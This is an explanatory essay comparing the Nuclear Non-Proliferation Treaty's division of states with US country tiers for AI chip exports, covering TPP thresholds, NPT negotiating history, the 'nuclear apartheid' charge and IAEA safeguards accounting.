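# Unequal nonproliferation regimes, from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to country tiers in AI chip export rules

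## What makes a nonproliferation regime discriminatory

A nonproliferation regime is a set of rules for keeping a dangerous technology from spreading to states that do not yet have it. Two such regimes, created more than half a century apart, sort countries into classes. The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose text is published by the UN disarmament office, UNODA, divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a regulation issued in January 2025 by the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, divided the world's buyers of AI chips into three groups: close partners; arms-embargoed countries (including China), together with Macau; and everybody else.

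The main difference is that states joined the NPT, which no single government can rewrite, while the chip rule is a national regulation that no buyer country signed. One government wrote the chip rule and later dropped it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, records that the Bureau told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. The Bureau filed a different rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule restored older country-based requirements and added five countries, including Brazil and Singapore.

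The NPT and the chip rule also bind different parties. A non-nuclear-weapon state that joins the NPT promises not to build nuclear weapons. The chip rule bound sellers, wherever they were, and so restricted only supply. Countries in its middle group made no promise and remained free to design and make their own AI chips if they could.

A discriminatory regime is a set of rules that openly gives some states rights to a technology that it denies to others. The term leaves open whether the discrimination is justified. The rules themselves must treat states differently, so unequal circumstances are not enough. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, every member gives up chemical weapons, and the members that had stockpiles agreed to destroy them, so that regime is not discriminatory, however unequal its members are in other ways. The price of a large data centre keeps most poor countries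 from building one, but this is not discriminatory in the same sense because no rule denies them the right to build it.

Discriminatory regimes differ in whether a state can change class. The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so nothing a state does now can change its class. Under the chip export rules, US officials can move a country between lists whenever they like, so its access to chips may improve or worsen.

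### Fissile material, chips and weights

A regime of this kind needs a bottleneck, something that a would-be builder needs and cannot easily make. For nuclear weapons, the bottleneck is fissile material. The basic physics of a fission bomb has been public for decades, and a competent state can find engineers to work on a design, but it cannot buy the right kind of uranium or plutonium on the open market.

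Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, nowadays by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to 3 to 5%, while weapon designers want about 90%. Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and chemists must then separate it from intensely radioactive spent fuel, a process called reprocessing. One bomb takes a few kilograms of plutonium or tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and a state needs specialized plants to obtain either.

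The nearest equivalent for AI is computing power. The Congressional Research Service briefing *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes semiconductors as essential building blocks of AI. An AI model is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of mathematical operations, mostly multiplications and additions. An AI chip is a processor that can do enormous numbers of these operations at once.

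The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 rule includes a short primer on how developers make an AI model. They first write the model's architecture, the arrangement of its operations, in computer code. At that stage its outputs are close to meaningless. They then train the model by feeding it large quantities of data while an algorithm evaluates the outputs and keeps adjusting the model's numerical parameters, called weights, to improve them. Anyone with a copy of the trained weights and enough chips can run the finished model, which means putting a new input through the same operations using those weights.

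The Bureau used this account to choose what to control. Model architectures are often public or can be reverse engineered, so the trained weights are the part most worth stealing. Developers of the most advanced models need large clusters of advanced chips to produce those weights. The 2025 rule therefore covered advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models, except for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights anyway.

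Like uranium enrichment plants, chip clusters are expensive, bulky and hard to build from nothing, but chips make a worse bottleneck. Inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, and uranium enriched to 90% has few civilian uses. A chip has no comparable physical property that indicates its use, and the same cluster can help design a weapon one week and read hospital scans the next. People can also use chips on another continent over a network, without any goods crossing a border, whereas building a bomb requires having the enriched uranium itself.

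Model weights are even harder to guard. Careful accounting may reveal the theft of a kilogram of plutonium because the material is missing, but copying a set of weights leaves the original in place. The Bureau pointed out that a thief can then send copies anywhere in the world instantly.

### Export licences and the foreign direct product rule

An export licence is government permission to sell, re-export or transfer a controlled item. Suppose a company wants to ship AI chips to a data centre abroad. Its lawyers check the Commerce Department's control list to see whether the chip needs a licence for that destination and customer. If it does, they look for a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. If no exception covers the sale, the company applies for a licence, and the department decides under a review policy it has already published.

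Most of the discrimination comes from that review policy. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant a licence unless they have a reason to refuse, while under a presumption of denial the applicant has to give them a reason to grant it. The chip rule of October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), applied a presumption of denial to exports to arms-embargoed countries and Macau, and a presumption of approval to exports to most other destinations. A customer lost the presumption of approval, wherever its data centre was, if it or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in an embargoed country or Macau. Two firms in the same Gulf city could therefore get different treatment because one had a parent company in Beijing.

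US export controls reach beyond goods leaving American ports. They would achieve little otherwise, because factories elsewhere, above all in Taiwan, make most advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* (2026), the jurisdiction chapter of the export regulations as of August 2026, covers everything in the United States and every US-origin item wherever it is. It also covers foreign goods in which controlled US parts make up more than a set share of the value, generally 25%, or 10% for a few heavily restricted destinations.

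The foreign direct product rule catches goods with no US parts in them at all. A foreign-made item comes under US rules if it is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product, or whose major equipment is. For AI chips there are two further conditions: the chip must fit the performance definition on the control list, and its destination must be one that the rule covers. Take a designer outside the United States who draws up a powerful AI chip with American design software and has a Taiwanese factory make it on American machines. The finished chip may never come near the United States, and yet selling it to a buyer in China can take Washington's permission. (Only "can", because falling under the regulations does not in itself create a need for a licence. Other provisions settle that.)

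The United States could attempt alone what would otherwise take an agreement among all the chip-making states. *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, a legal commentary on the first chip controls of October 2022, notes that every high-end chip in the world had some direct or indirect connection to the United States, and that China lacked domestic substitutes of equal quality. The United States keeps this leverage only as long as both conditions hold.

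### Total processing performance

A country list is only half of such a regime. Officials also need a line through the technology, so that everyone knows which chips the lists apply to. The US measure is total processing performance (TPP), and the Bureau of Industry and Security defines it this way:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula multiplies this rate by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Data sheets already count this way, so in practice the score is the advertised rate times the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together.

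For example, NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the main version of its H100, a data-centre chip widely used to train AI models. The chip reaches that rate only with sparsity, a technique that lets it skip some multiplications by zero. According to a footnote in an earlier data sheet, NVIDIA (2024), the rate is half as large without sparsity. The Bureau counts only this lower rate, about 989 trillion, and 989 times 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800.

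| Bit length | Advertised rate (trillions per second) | Rate without sparsity | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 67 | 67 | about 4,300 |
| 16 | 1,979 | about 989 | about 15,800 |
| 8 | 3,958 | 1,979 | about 15,800 |

The H100 has the same score at 8 bits and 16 bits because it processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. It scores much lower at 64 bits, the precision that scientific simulations often need, but the Bureau uses the highest score.

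The main threshold in the 2025 rule was a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. A second test uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing circuitry in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of only 1,600 still counts if its density is 5.92 or more, which means an area of about 270 square millimetres or less. Without this test, a buyer could build a powerful machine from many small chips, each just under the main limit.

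Officials set the 4,800 threshold, and nothing in physics requires that number. Because chips improve every year, the threshold will cover more and more ordinary chips if officials leave it unchanged.

### Stability and legitimacy

An unequal regime may last even if the excluded countries ought not to accept it, or fail even if they should, but people who argue about these regimes often treat the two questions as one.

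A regime is stable to the extent that states join it, comply with it and stay in it, and that those outside the favoured group cannot easily get the technology elsewhere. States do not join a national export rule, so the equivalent of joining is other supplier countries adopting matching controls, and the equivalent of staying in is the government that wrote the rule keeping it. The 2025 rule did badly on the last measure, since the Bureau abandoned it within about four months of publishing it.

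Legitimacy is a matter of whether those bound by a regime have good reason to accept it. That is a judgement about reasons, so a government's complaints are evidence without being proof (governments complain about fair rules too). Four things bear on the judgement:

- Consent: did the states under the restriction agree to it, and could they have refused at a bearable cost?
- Reciprocity: do the favoured states owe something in return, and do they deliver it?
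- Even application: do like cases get like treatment, whether the state concerned is a friend or a rival?
- Results: does the regime bring the safety that is its excuse, and do the excluded share in it?

A regime can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others, and people who weigh them differently will reach different verdicts on the same facts. It is especially hard to check whether export licensing rules are applied evenly. When a commenter asked for fuller licensing data, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that, with limited exceptions, US law requires it to withhold certain categories of information.

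The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was openly unequal, but there is a respectable case that it was consensual and reciprocal. It fixed the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan at a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan signed it, all three navies scrapped ships, and the Americans and British agreed not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty lapsed two years later.

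By contrast, China had no say in the American chip controls of October 2022. *Export Controls* (2024), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its chip rules in a form it could enforce before the public comment period ended, partly to stop buyers from stockpiling. The United States accepted no limit on its own chips in exchange. The controls' advantage was that China could not get equivalent chips anywhere else at the time.

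## How the nuclear treaty divided states into two classes, 1945 to 1970

The first plan for controlling nuclear weapons would eventually have put every state under the same rule. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that the United Nations create an International Atomic Development Authority, which would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security and license and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs once the authority was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban first, with three months for the United States to destroy its bombs. Neither government would move first, and the plan failed.

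*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker 1980), a history by a member of the Egyptian delegation to the later treaty talks, begins the treaty's history with a series of Irish proposals at the United Nations between 1958 and 1961. Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, thought that general disarmament would take a long time and might never come if more states acquired nuclear weapons in the meantime. He expected the danger to grow much faster than the number of nuclear states, because small states had less to lose from a nuclear war than large ones, revolutionary groups might get hold of bombs, and local wars tended to draw in the great powers. Aiken also argued that the nuclear powers had to promise first not to hand weapons over, because otherwise a state might build its own for fear that its rival was about to receive some.

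Delegates objected to the inequality at once. France, little more than a year from its first test, refused to be excluded while others were still adding to their stockpiles. Argentina, which was not seeking the bomb, complained that the proposal would give legal sanction to an unequal situation. The American delegate, Henry Cabot Lodge, objected instead that nobody could verify such a promise. At the time, the United States was also arranging to store nuclear weapons in Europe and release them to NATO commanders in a war. According to Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a set of teaching materials, experts of the late 1950s worried far more about American bombs reaching West Germany and other allies than about countries like North Korea or Iran.

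In 1958 Aiken got a vote on a single paragraph of his draft, which said that more nuclear states would mean more danger. It passed by 37 votes to none, but 44 states, including the United States, abstained, and he withdrew the rest of the draft. By 1961 the opposition had softened, and the General Assembly adopted an Irish resolution calling for an international agreement.

### Kennedy's forecast

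On 21 March 1963, a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a ban on nuclear tests. Kennedy answered that he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then imagined a president in the 1970s facing a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have the weapons (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*).

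People still quote the figure of 25, usually without its context. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban, listed no countries, and made the forecast conditional ("unless we are successful"). By the end of 1975 six states had tested a nuclear device, and most analysts think Israel also had weapons by then. The forecast was far too high, but that alone is weak evidence of what the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved, because nobody knows how many states would have built weapons without it. At the same news conference Kennedy said he was hopeful about plans for a shared NATO nuclear force, which became the main obstacle to a nonproliferation treaty.

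### The Geneva talks

China exploded its first nuclear bomb in October 1964. The next year, the United States and the Soviet Union each produced a draft nonproliferation treaty. The American draft would have allowed a NATO fleet carrying nuclear missiles, as long as the number of states and organizations able to use nuclear weapons on their own did not increase. The Soviet draft prohibited any such arrangement, mainly to keep West Germany from gaining access to nuclear weapons.

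In November 1965, while the two powers still disagreed, the General Assembly adopted resolution 2028, which set five principles for the treaty. The treaty should have no loopholes, be a step towards disarmament, have workable provisions, and leave states free to agree on regional nuclear-free zones. The remaining principle, which the states without the bomb quoted most often, called for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers.

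The talks took place in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva. Five members came from NATO, five came from the Soviet bloc, and eight were non-aligned, belonging to neither alliance. France left its seat empty. West Germany and Japan, two of the countries best able to build a bomb, had no seat and had to work through allies.

The United States and the Soviet Union settled the NATO question between themselves. The Americans dropped the plan for a NATO nuclear fleet, and the Soviets accepted American weapons on allied soil under American control. On 24 August 1967 they submitted identical drafts with no article on inspection or disarmament. They revised the text three times in the first half of 1968.

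On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. According to the list of votes published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against. The abstainers included France, India, Brazil, Argentina and Spain, and 13 of the 21 were African. The treaty came into force on 5 March 1970, once the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states had ratified it.

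### What the articles require

Seven of the treaty's eleven articles matter most here:

- Article I: nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, or control over them, to anyone. They also promise not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them.
- Article II: non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire such devices, and not to seek or accept help in making them.
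- Article III: non-nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards, meaning inspection and accounting by the IAEA to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. All parties promise not to export nuclear material, or specialized equipment for producing or processing it, to these states unless safeguards apply.
- Article IV: every party keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, provided it respects Articles I and II, and all promise to share equipment and knowledge as fully as possible. (How far this right extends became a long dispute.)
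- Article VI: every party promises to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general disarmament.
- Article IX: this sets out how states join, and defines a nuclear-weapon state.
- Article X: a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. After 25 years the parties decide by majority whether the treaty continues indefinitely or for a further fixed period or periods.

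Shaker points out that the treaty's first two articles are only partly symmetrical. Nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, and non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive them, but only the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to manufacture them. Article I also doesn't stop one nuclear-weapon state from helping another to make weapons, a gap that India noticed in the 1967 draft and that remained in the final text.

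The division depends on one sentence in Article IX, which defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The size of a state's arsenal, its conduct and the threats it faces are irrelevant. China met the deadline by two years. India exploded a device in 1974, seven years too late, so it could join only by giving up the option of having nuclear weapons, which China kept. China did not have to sign the treaty to gain this status. Kumar (2020) notes in *NPT@50*, a study of India's decision on the treaty, that it recognized China as a nuclear-weapon state even though China had stayed out of the talks.

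A date in the past was practical because a future deadline would have invited states to rush to test before it. But any such date is arbitrary, and this one is almost impossible to move, because every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every treaty party on the IAEA's governing board must approve any amendment.

The duties also differ in how easily anyone can tell whether a state has kept them.

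| Duty | Who owes it | Time limit | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to make or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Immediate | IAEA inspectors, by accounting for nuclear material |
| To conclude a safeguards agreement (Article III) | Non-nuclear-weapon states | For founding members, talks within 180 days and an agreement in force 18 months after talks begin | The IAEA, which is the other party to the agreement |
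| To negotiate on disarmament (Article VI) | All parties | "At an early date" for ending the arms race, none for disarmament | Nobody |

The Fiker Institute (2025) describes non-proliferation as the most detailed of the treaty's three main aims, the others being disarmament and peaceful nuclear energy. A state that builds a bomb clearly breaks Article II, but Article VI requires only that states negotiate disarmament in good faith, and when talks fail each side can blame the other. India's government called the Article VI commitment an "imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it".

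The non-aligned states knew that the disarmament promise was weak when they asked for it. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967), the Indian representative, V. C. Trivedi, conceded that the nuclear powers would not accept a specific disarmament programme. He asked instead for a separate article affirming their "solemn resolve" to disarm. He thought even this would improve on the August draft, which mentioned disarmament only in its preamble. In the 1963 treaty against atmospheric testing, the promise to seek an end to all tests was also in the preamble, and four years later that end looked further off than before.

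### What the objectors won

Some of the angriest opposition came from America's allies. Konrad Adenauer, the former West German chancellor, compared the treaty with the Morgenthau Plan, a wartime American scheme to strip Germany of its heavy industry. West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its soil. In 1967 it worried that inspectors might carry off commercial secrets from its civilian nuclear industry, while competitors in the nuclear-weapon states would face no inspections. It also wanted to keep open the possibility that a united Europe might one day have its own nuclear forces.

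The allies won favourable inspection terms. The European Community's nuclear agency, Euratom, kept its own inspectors, because Article III lets states make their agreements with the IAEA jointly. The preamble favours checking the flow of nuclear material at certain "strategic points" over giving inspectors access to the whole plant. In December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their own civilian plants to the IAEA, though the treaty did not oblige them to. American officials also told their allies that a fully federated Europe could inherit the nuclear status of one of its members.

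The 25-year term was another concession. The August 1967 drafts gave the treaty unlimited duration. Italy, which had a seat in Geneva, proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically except for governments that had given notice to leave. West Germany and Japan also disliked binding themselves permanently when the technology and their own security might change. The January 1968 draft set the term at 25 years, but a majority would then decide on extension for everyone, which weakened the concession. (In 1995 the parties made the treaty permanent.) West Germany, Italy and Japan all signed before the treaty came into force but did not ratify it until 1975 or 1976.

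The objectors disagreed about nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use to dig canals and free natural gas. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to ban them for non-nuclear-weapon states, since a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city. Most governments accepted the ban, though Italy and Japan did so with the reservation that it should lapse if someone invented a nuclear explosive useless as a weapon. Brazil and India refused. Trivedi told the committee in June 1967 that Switzerland did not make cars, but that this did not mean it would sign away the right to make them. The majority was correct that peaceful and military devices could not be separated technically, and India's own officials knew it. In a secret note of April 1968 that Kumar found in the archives, the diplomat M. A. Husain called the distinction "scientifically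 untenable". As compensation for the ban, Article V offers non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of peaceful explosions at a price that excludes research and development costs.

The non-aligned states also wanted protection from the weapons they were giving up. In 1966 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, proposed a clause banning the use of nuclear weapons against treaty members that had none on their territory. The clause would not have protected West Germany, where the United States kept nuclear weapons, and the Americans had nearly always opposed bans on use. As Shaker recounts, the nuclear powers kept guarantees out of the treaty. They instead offered a Security Council resolution that welcomed their stated intention to help a treaty member under nuclear attack or threat. India, Pakistan, Brazil, Algeria and France abstained. The promise depended on Security Council action, which each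 of the three guarantors could veto.

The objectors made other gains late in the negotiations. Article VI grew out of a disarmament article that Mexico had proposed. The sponsors also provided for a conference every five years to review how the treaty was working. In May 1968, when delegates were still uneasy about access to civilian technology, the sponsors rewrote the accompanying resolution. According to the United Nations record of the debate, the new wording affirmed the right of all signatories to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The objectors never got the nuclear powers to accept a duty as firm as their own, which resolution 2028 had seemed to promise.

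### The charge of nuclear apartheid

In March 1967, the Indian government was asking for a treaty that was not "discriminatory" or unequal (Parliament of India, 1967). Kumar traces the harsher phrase "atomic apartheid" to Indian statements in Geneva on 23 May 1967 and 27 February 1968, and credits both to Husain. Other writers credit Trivedi, who seems the more likely speaker on the first date because he spoke for India in the same committee two weeks later. In his long speech of September 1967, Trivedi made the case against an unequal treaty without using the word "apartheid".

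The phrase originally had a narrower target than the bomb. Indian delegates used it against an American proposal to sell peaceful explosions as a commercial service, which would have made every other country a permanent customer. Only later did "nuclear apartheid" become the usual name for the whole division between states with the bomb and states without it. (South Africa, whose system of racial rule supplied the metaphor, voted for the treaty.)

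Trivedi objected to that division because the danger in 1967 came from weapons that already existed, yet the draft put no limit on them and treated only the countries without them as suspect. If anyone deserved suspicion, he said, it was the powerful and the armed. He saw no balance "between a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other". The nuclear powers claimed that they needed the bomb for their security, and it is hard to see why that reasoning should hold for Britain, which had a nuclear-armed ally, and fail for India, which had fought a war with China in 1962 and had no such ally. The comparison with apartheid is most apt when applied to the division's permanence. A state could behave impeccably for fifty years and remain in the lower class because it had not exploded a nuclear device before the treaty's cutoff date.

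Trivedi could also cite the Western powers' own statements against them. In the 1950s British and French delegates had said that new countries would build the bomb unless the existing powers stopped producing it. The existing powers kept producing it, and France and China then built it too.

India was asking for less than its critics suggested. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1967) shows Trivedi denying that the non-aligned states wanted compensation. He said they wanted every country, nuclear or not, to stop making nuclear weapons. He pointed out that this fell short of disarmament, since no country would have to destroy the bombs it already had. The five powers would have kept their arsenals, so states would have remained unequal, but the same rule would have applied to all of them. Romania, a member of the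 Soviet bloc, made a similar complaint at the September meeting, saying that without steps towards disarmament the treaty would "legalize the division of the world".

Thirty years later India used the argument to defend its own bomb. It tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and that autumn Singh (1998), the prime minister's adviser on defence and foreign affairs, made the case to American readers in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He argued that the end of the Cold War had done little for India's security and that the nuclear powers showed no sign of moving decisively towards disarmament. India, he wrote, had always sought either disarmament by everyone or equal security for everyone. He thought the existing rules offered neither, because they legitimised the weapons of the Security Council's five permanent members but called for everyone else to disarm. He also pointed out that India sat between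 Pakistan and a rising China, and asked why nuclear deterrence would not work in India if it worked in the West.

This argument is hard to answer as a charge of inconsistency, but it is much weaker as a justification for India's tests, because the same reasoning would entitle Pakistan, and any other state with a dangerous neighbour, to the bomb. An Indian critic writing in Himal rejected the appeal to "nuclear apartheid" altogether, partly because India had long called deterrence abhorrent. Singh was defending India's right to make nuclear weapons, whereas in 1967 Trivedi had wanted every state to stop making them.

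India's motives had been mixed from the start. Kumar shows that by April 1968 the government had already decided not to sign. Husain advised against proposing amendments, in case India got them and then had to join. He doubted that limits on existing arsenals belonged in a treaty about the spread of weapons, but wanted India to keep demanding them to "justify our decision not to sign NPT". Haksar (1968), the prime minister's secretary, told her in a top-secret note, *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, to judge the treaty by India's own interests. This is good evidence against relying on India's speeches to explain why it refused, but the treaty was unequal whatever India's motives were.

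### The replies

Aiken had answered the charge of nuclear apartheid in 1961, before anyone used that term. He wrote that a state that gives up the bomb so that others will do the same serves its own vital interests better than it would by adding to the danger. In Geneva, the nuclear powers went further and denied that giving up the bomb was a sacrifice at all. They argued that a country without nuclear weapons gains most when its neighbours do not have them either, and that it saves the cost of an arms race.

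This reply is strong for most of the world. Few countries in Latin America or Scandinavia would have been safer with a bomb if a neighbour had also built one. But the reply is weaker for India, because Article II did not restrain China, the neighbour it feared. China had tested a bomb before the treaty's cutoff date, so the treaty let it keep its weapons. In April 1967 an Indian official told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Dawn, that India would renounce nuclear weapons in return for effective protection against Chinese nuclear threats. The Security Council resolution of 1968 offered much less protection than that.

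The other reply was that states had agreed to the terms. Black South Africans never agreed to apartheid and could not leave it, whereas governments could refuse the treaty or withdraw from it later. Some governments consented under pressure, since many relied on the United States or the Soviet Union for protection or aid. Even so, the objectors had bargained for three years and won real changes. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, so India broke no promise under the treaty when it tested a nuclear device in 1974.

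## How safeguards tried to separate nuclear power from nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised help with civilian nuclear energy to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. That exchange makes sense only if a government can run reactors without coming much closer to a weapon, or if inspectors would notice in time that it was trying to build one.

The first American officials to study the problem doubted that inspection could solve it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a 1946 State Department study that became the basis of Baruch's plan, describes peaceful and military nuclear work as largely "interchangeable and interdependent". The committee cited an estimate that guarding a single enrichment plant would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments, and it doubted that good scientists would want such a dreary job. It recommended the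 international authority that Baruch later proposed, which would run uranium mining, enrichment and plutonium separation, while nations and companies could make radioactive tracers for medicine and run small research reactors.

### Atoms for Peace

That plan failed, and American secrecy didn't stop the Soviet Union and Britain from soon building their own bombs. In his *Atoms for Peace* speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953 (Eisenhower Library, 1953), President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency. The agency would store the material and allocate it for medicine, farming and electricity in "power-starved areas", leaving the powers with less for bombs. Eisenhower saw it as an advantage that the plan could start without a worldwide inspection system.

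The plan for a fissile-material bank failed. *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, a 1997 book by Fischer, an official who had helped negotiate the agency's statute, lists pledges of 5,000 kg of uranium-235 from the United States, 50 kg from the Soviet Union and 20 kg from Britain. Meanwhile, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960. The IAEA opened in 1957 to both promote nuclear technology and check that nobody put it to military use.

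Critics thought it perverse to fight the spread of nuclear weapons by spreading the industry that could make them. Fischer replies that the technology was going to spread anyway, and that the United States could only choose whether controls went with it. His argument is plausible in the long run, but foreign help could still let a country build a bomb years sooner. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

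The 1968 treaty turned Eisenhower's offer into the "inalienable right" of Article IV, which covers all parties "without discrimination". Article III requires safeguards to avoid hampering a country's economic or technological development. The treaty therefore relied on inspectors visiting nationally owned plants, an arrangement the 1946 committee had rejected.

### How inspectors check

A committee in Vienna worked out the inspection rules in 1970 and 1971. The United States, the Soviet Union and Canada wanted inspectors to have wide access. Japan wanted the IAEA to check only that each state was running its accounting system properly, without testing the results. Japan lost, so inspectors take their own measurements. But the European states without nuclear weapons secured a rule that inspectors on routine visits would normally see only nuclear material at places the state had declared, and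 only at points agreed in advance.

A state under these rules declares all its nuclear material and the design of its plants. Inspectors then audit the material much as an accountant audits cash. For each plant they calculate the "material unaccounted for" (MUF):

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a store opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. The books show 110 kg. If inspectors measure 109.5 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 0.5 kg. MUF should be zero in a store full of sealed containers, but it almost never is in a plant that processes liquids and powders, because some material sticks in the pipes and every measurement has an error. In a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, so accounting alone could miss enough for several bombs.

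An operator could replace fuel with dummies, or borrow material from another plant for the day of an inspection, so inspectors also use seals and cameras. An unbroken seal shows that nobody has opened a container since the last visit, and a camera records anyone moving fuel. When an interim accord between the United States and Iran raised hopes of a return to Iranian sites, the IAEA's head said that inspectors would first check whether their seals were intact (Kelly, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026). During 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 field verifications, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and checked more than 24,000 seals (Xinhua, *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility*, 2026).

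Inspectors also need to know how much missing material is enough to matter and how quickly they must detect the loss. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It also estimates "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb if it had everything else ready.

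| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in unused compounds or mixtures | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

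Conversion time guides how quickly the agency aims to detect diversion, and therefore how often it inspects. The agency can check low-enriched uranium about once a year and still hope to warn of diversion before a bomb exists. For separated plutonium, its traditional goal has been to check about once a month, which may be too late to give that warning.

An advisory group proposed the IAEA's detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's 8 kg. He estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it used the lower figure. Its members have been unwilling to pay for that, so the 8 kg figure partly reflects budget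 limits.

Safeguards also differ between the treaty's two classes of states. A non-nuclear-weapon state must accept them on all its peaceful nuclear material. A nuclear-weapon state offers a list of plants, the IAEA picks some of them to inspect, and the state can withdraw material from safeguards under the terms of its agreement. The requirement for non-nuclear-weapon states has a gap, because a government may take material out of safeguards to fuel a submarine after making arrangements with the IAEA.

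### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted inspections. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium and build a bomb. Routledge's *Dismantling the Iraqi Nuclear Programme*, a history of those inspections, credits the IAEA with finding the programme and taking it apart. Some of the secret work had gone on in undeclared buildings at a research centre the agency's inspectors had visited for years. On those visits, they had gone to the declared buildings and counted the declared material.

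The 1971 rules already allowed the IAEA to carry out "special inspections" beyond the declared sites, but the agency needed a reason to ask for one, which its routine work was unlikely to provide. In 1993 it began looking for ways to check that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct.

The result, in 1997, was the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extra agreement. A state that signs must report on much more than its nuclear material, including uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, every building on a nuclear site and the manufacture of specialized equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that may reveal traces of past enrichment.

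The protocol also allows the IAEA to eventually reach a "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use. Without a protocol, the agency can vouch only for the material the state has declared. According to IAEA (2025), 138 states had both a protocol and full safeguards in mid-2025. The agency had reached the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

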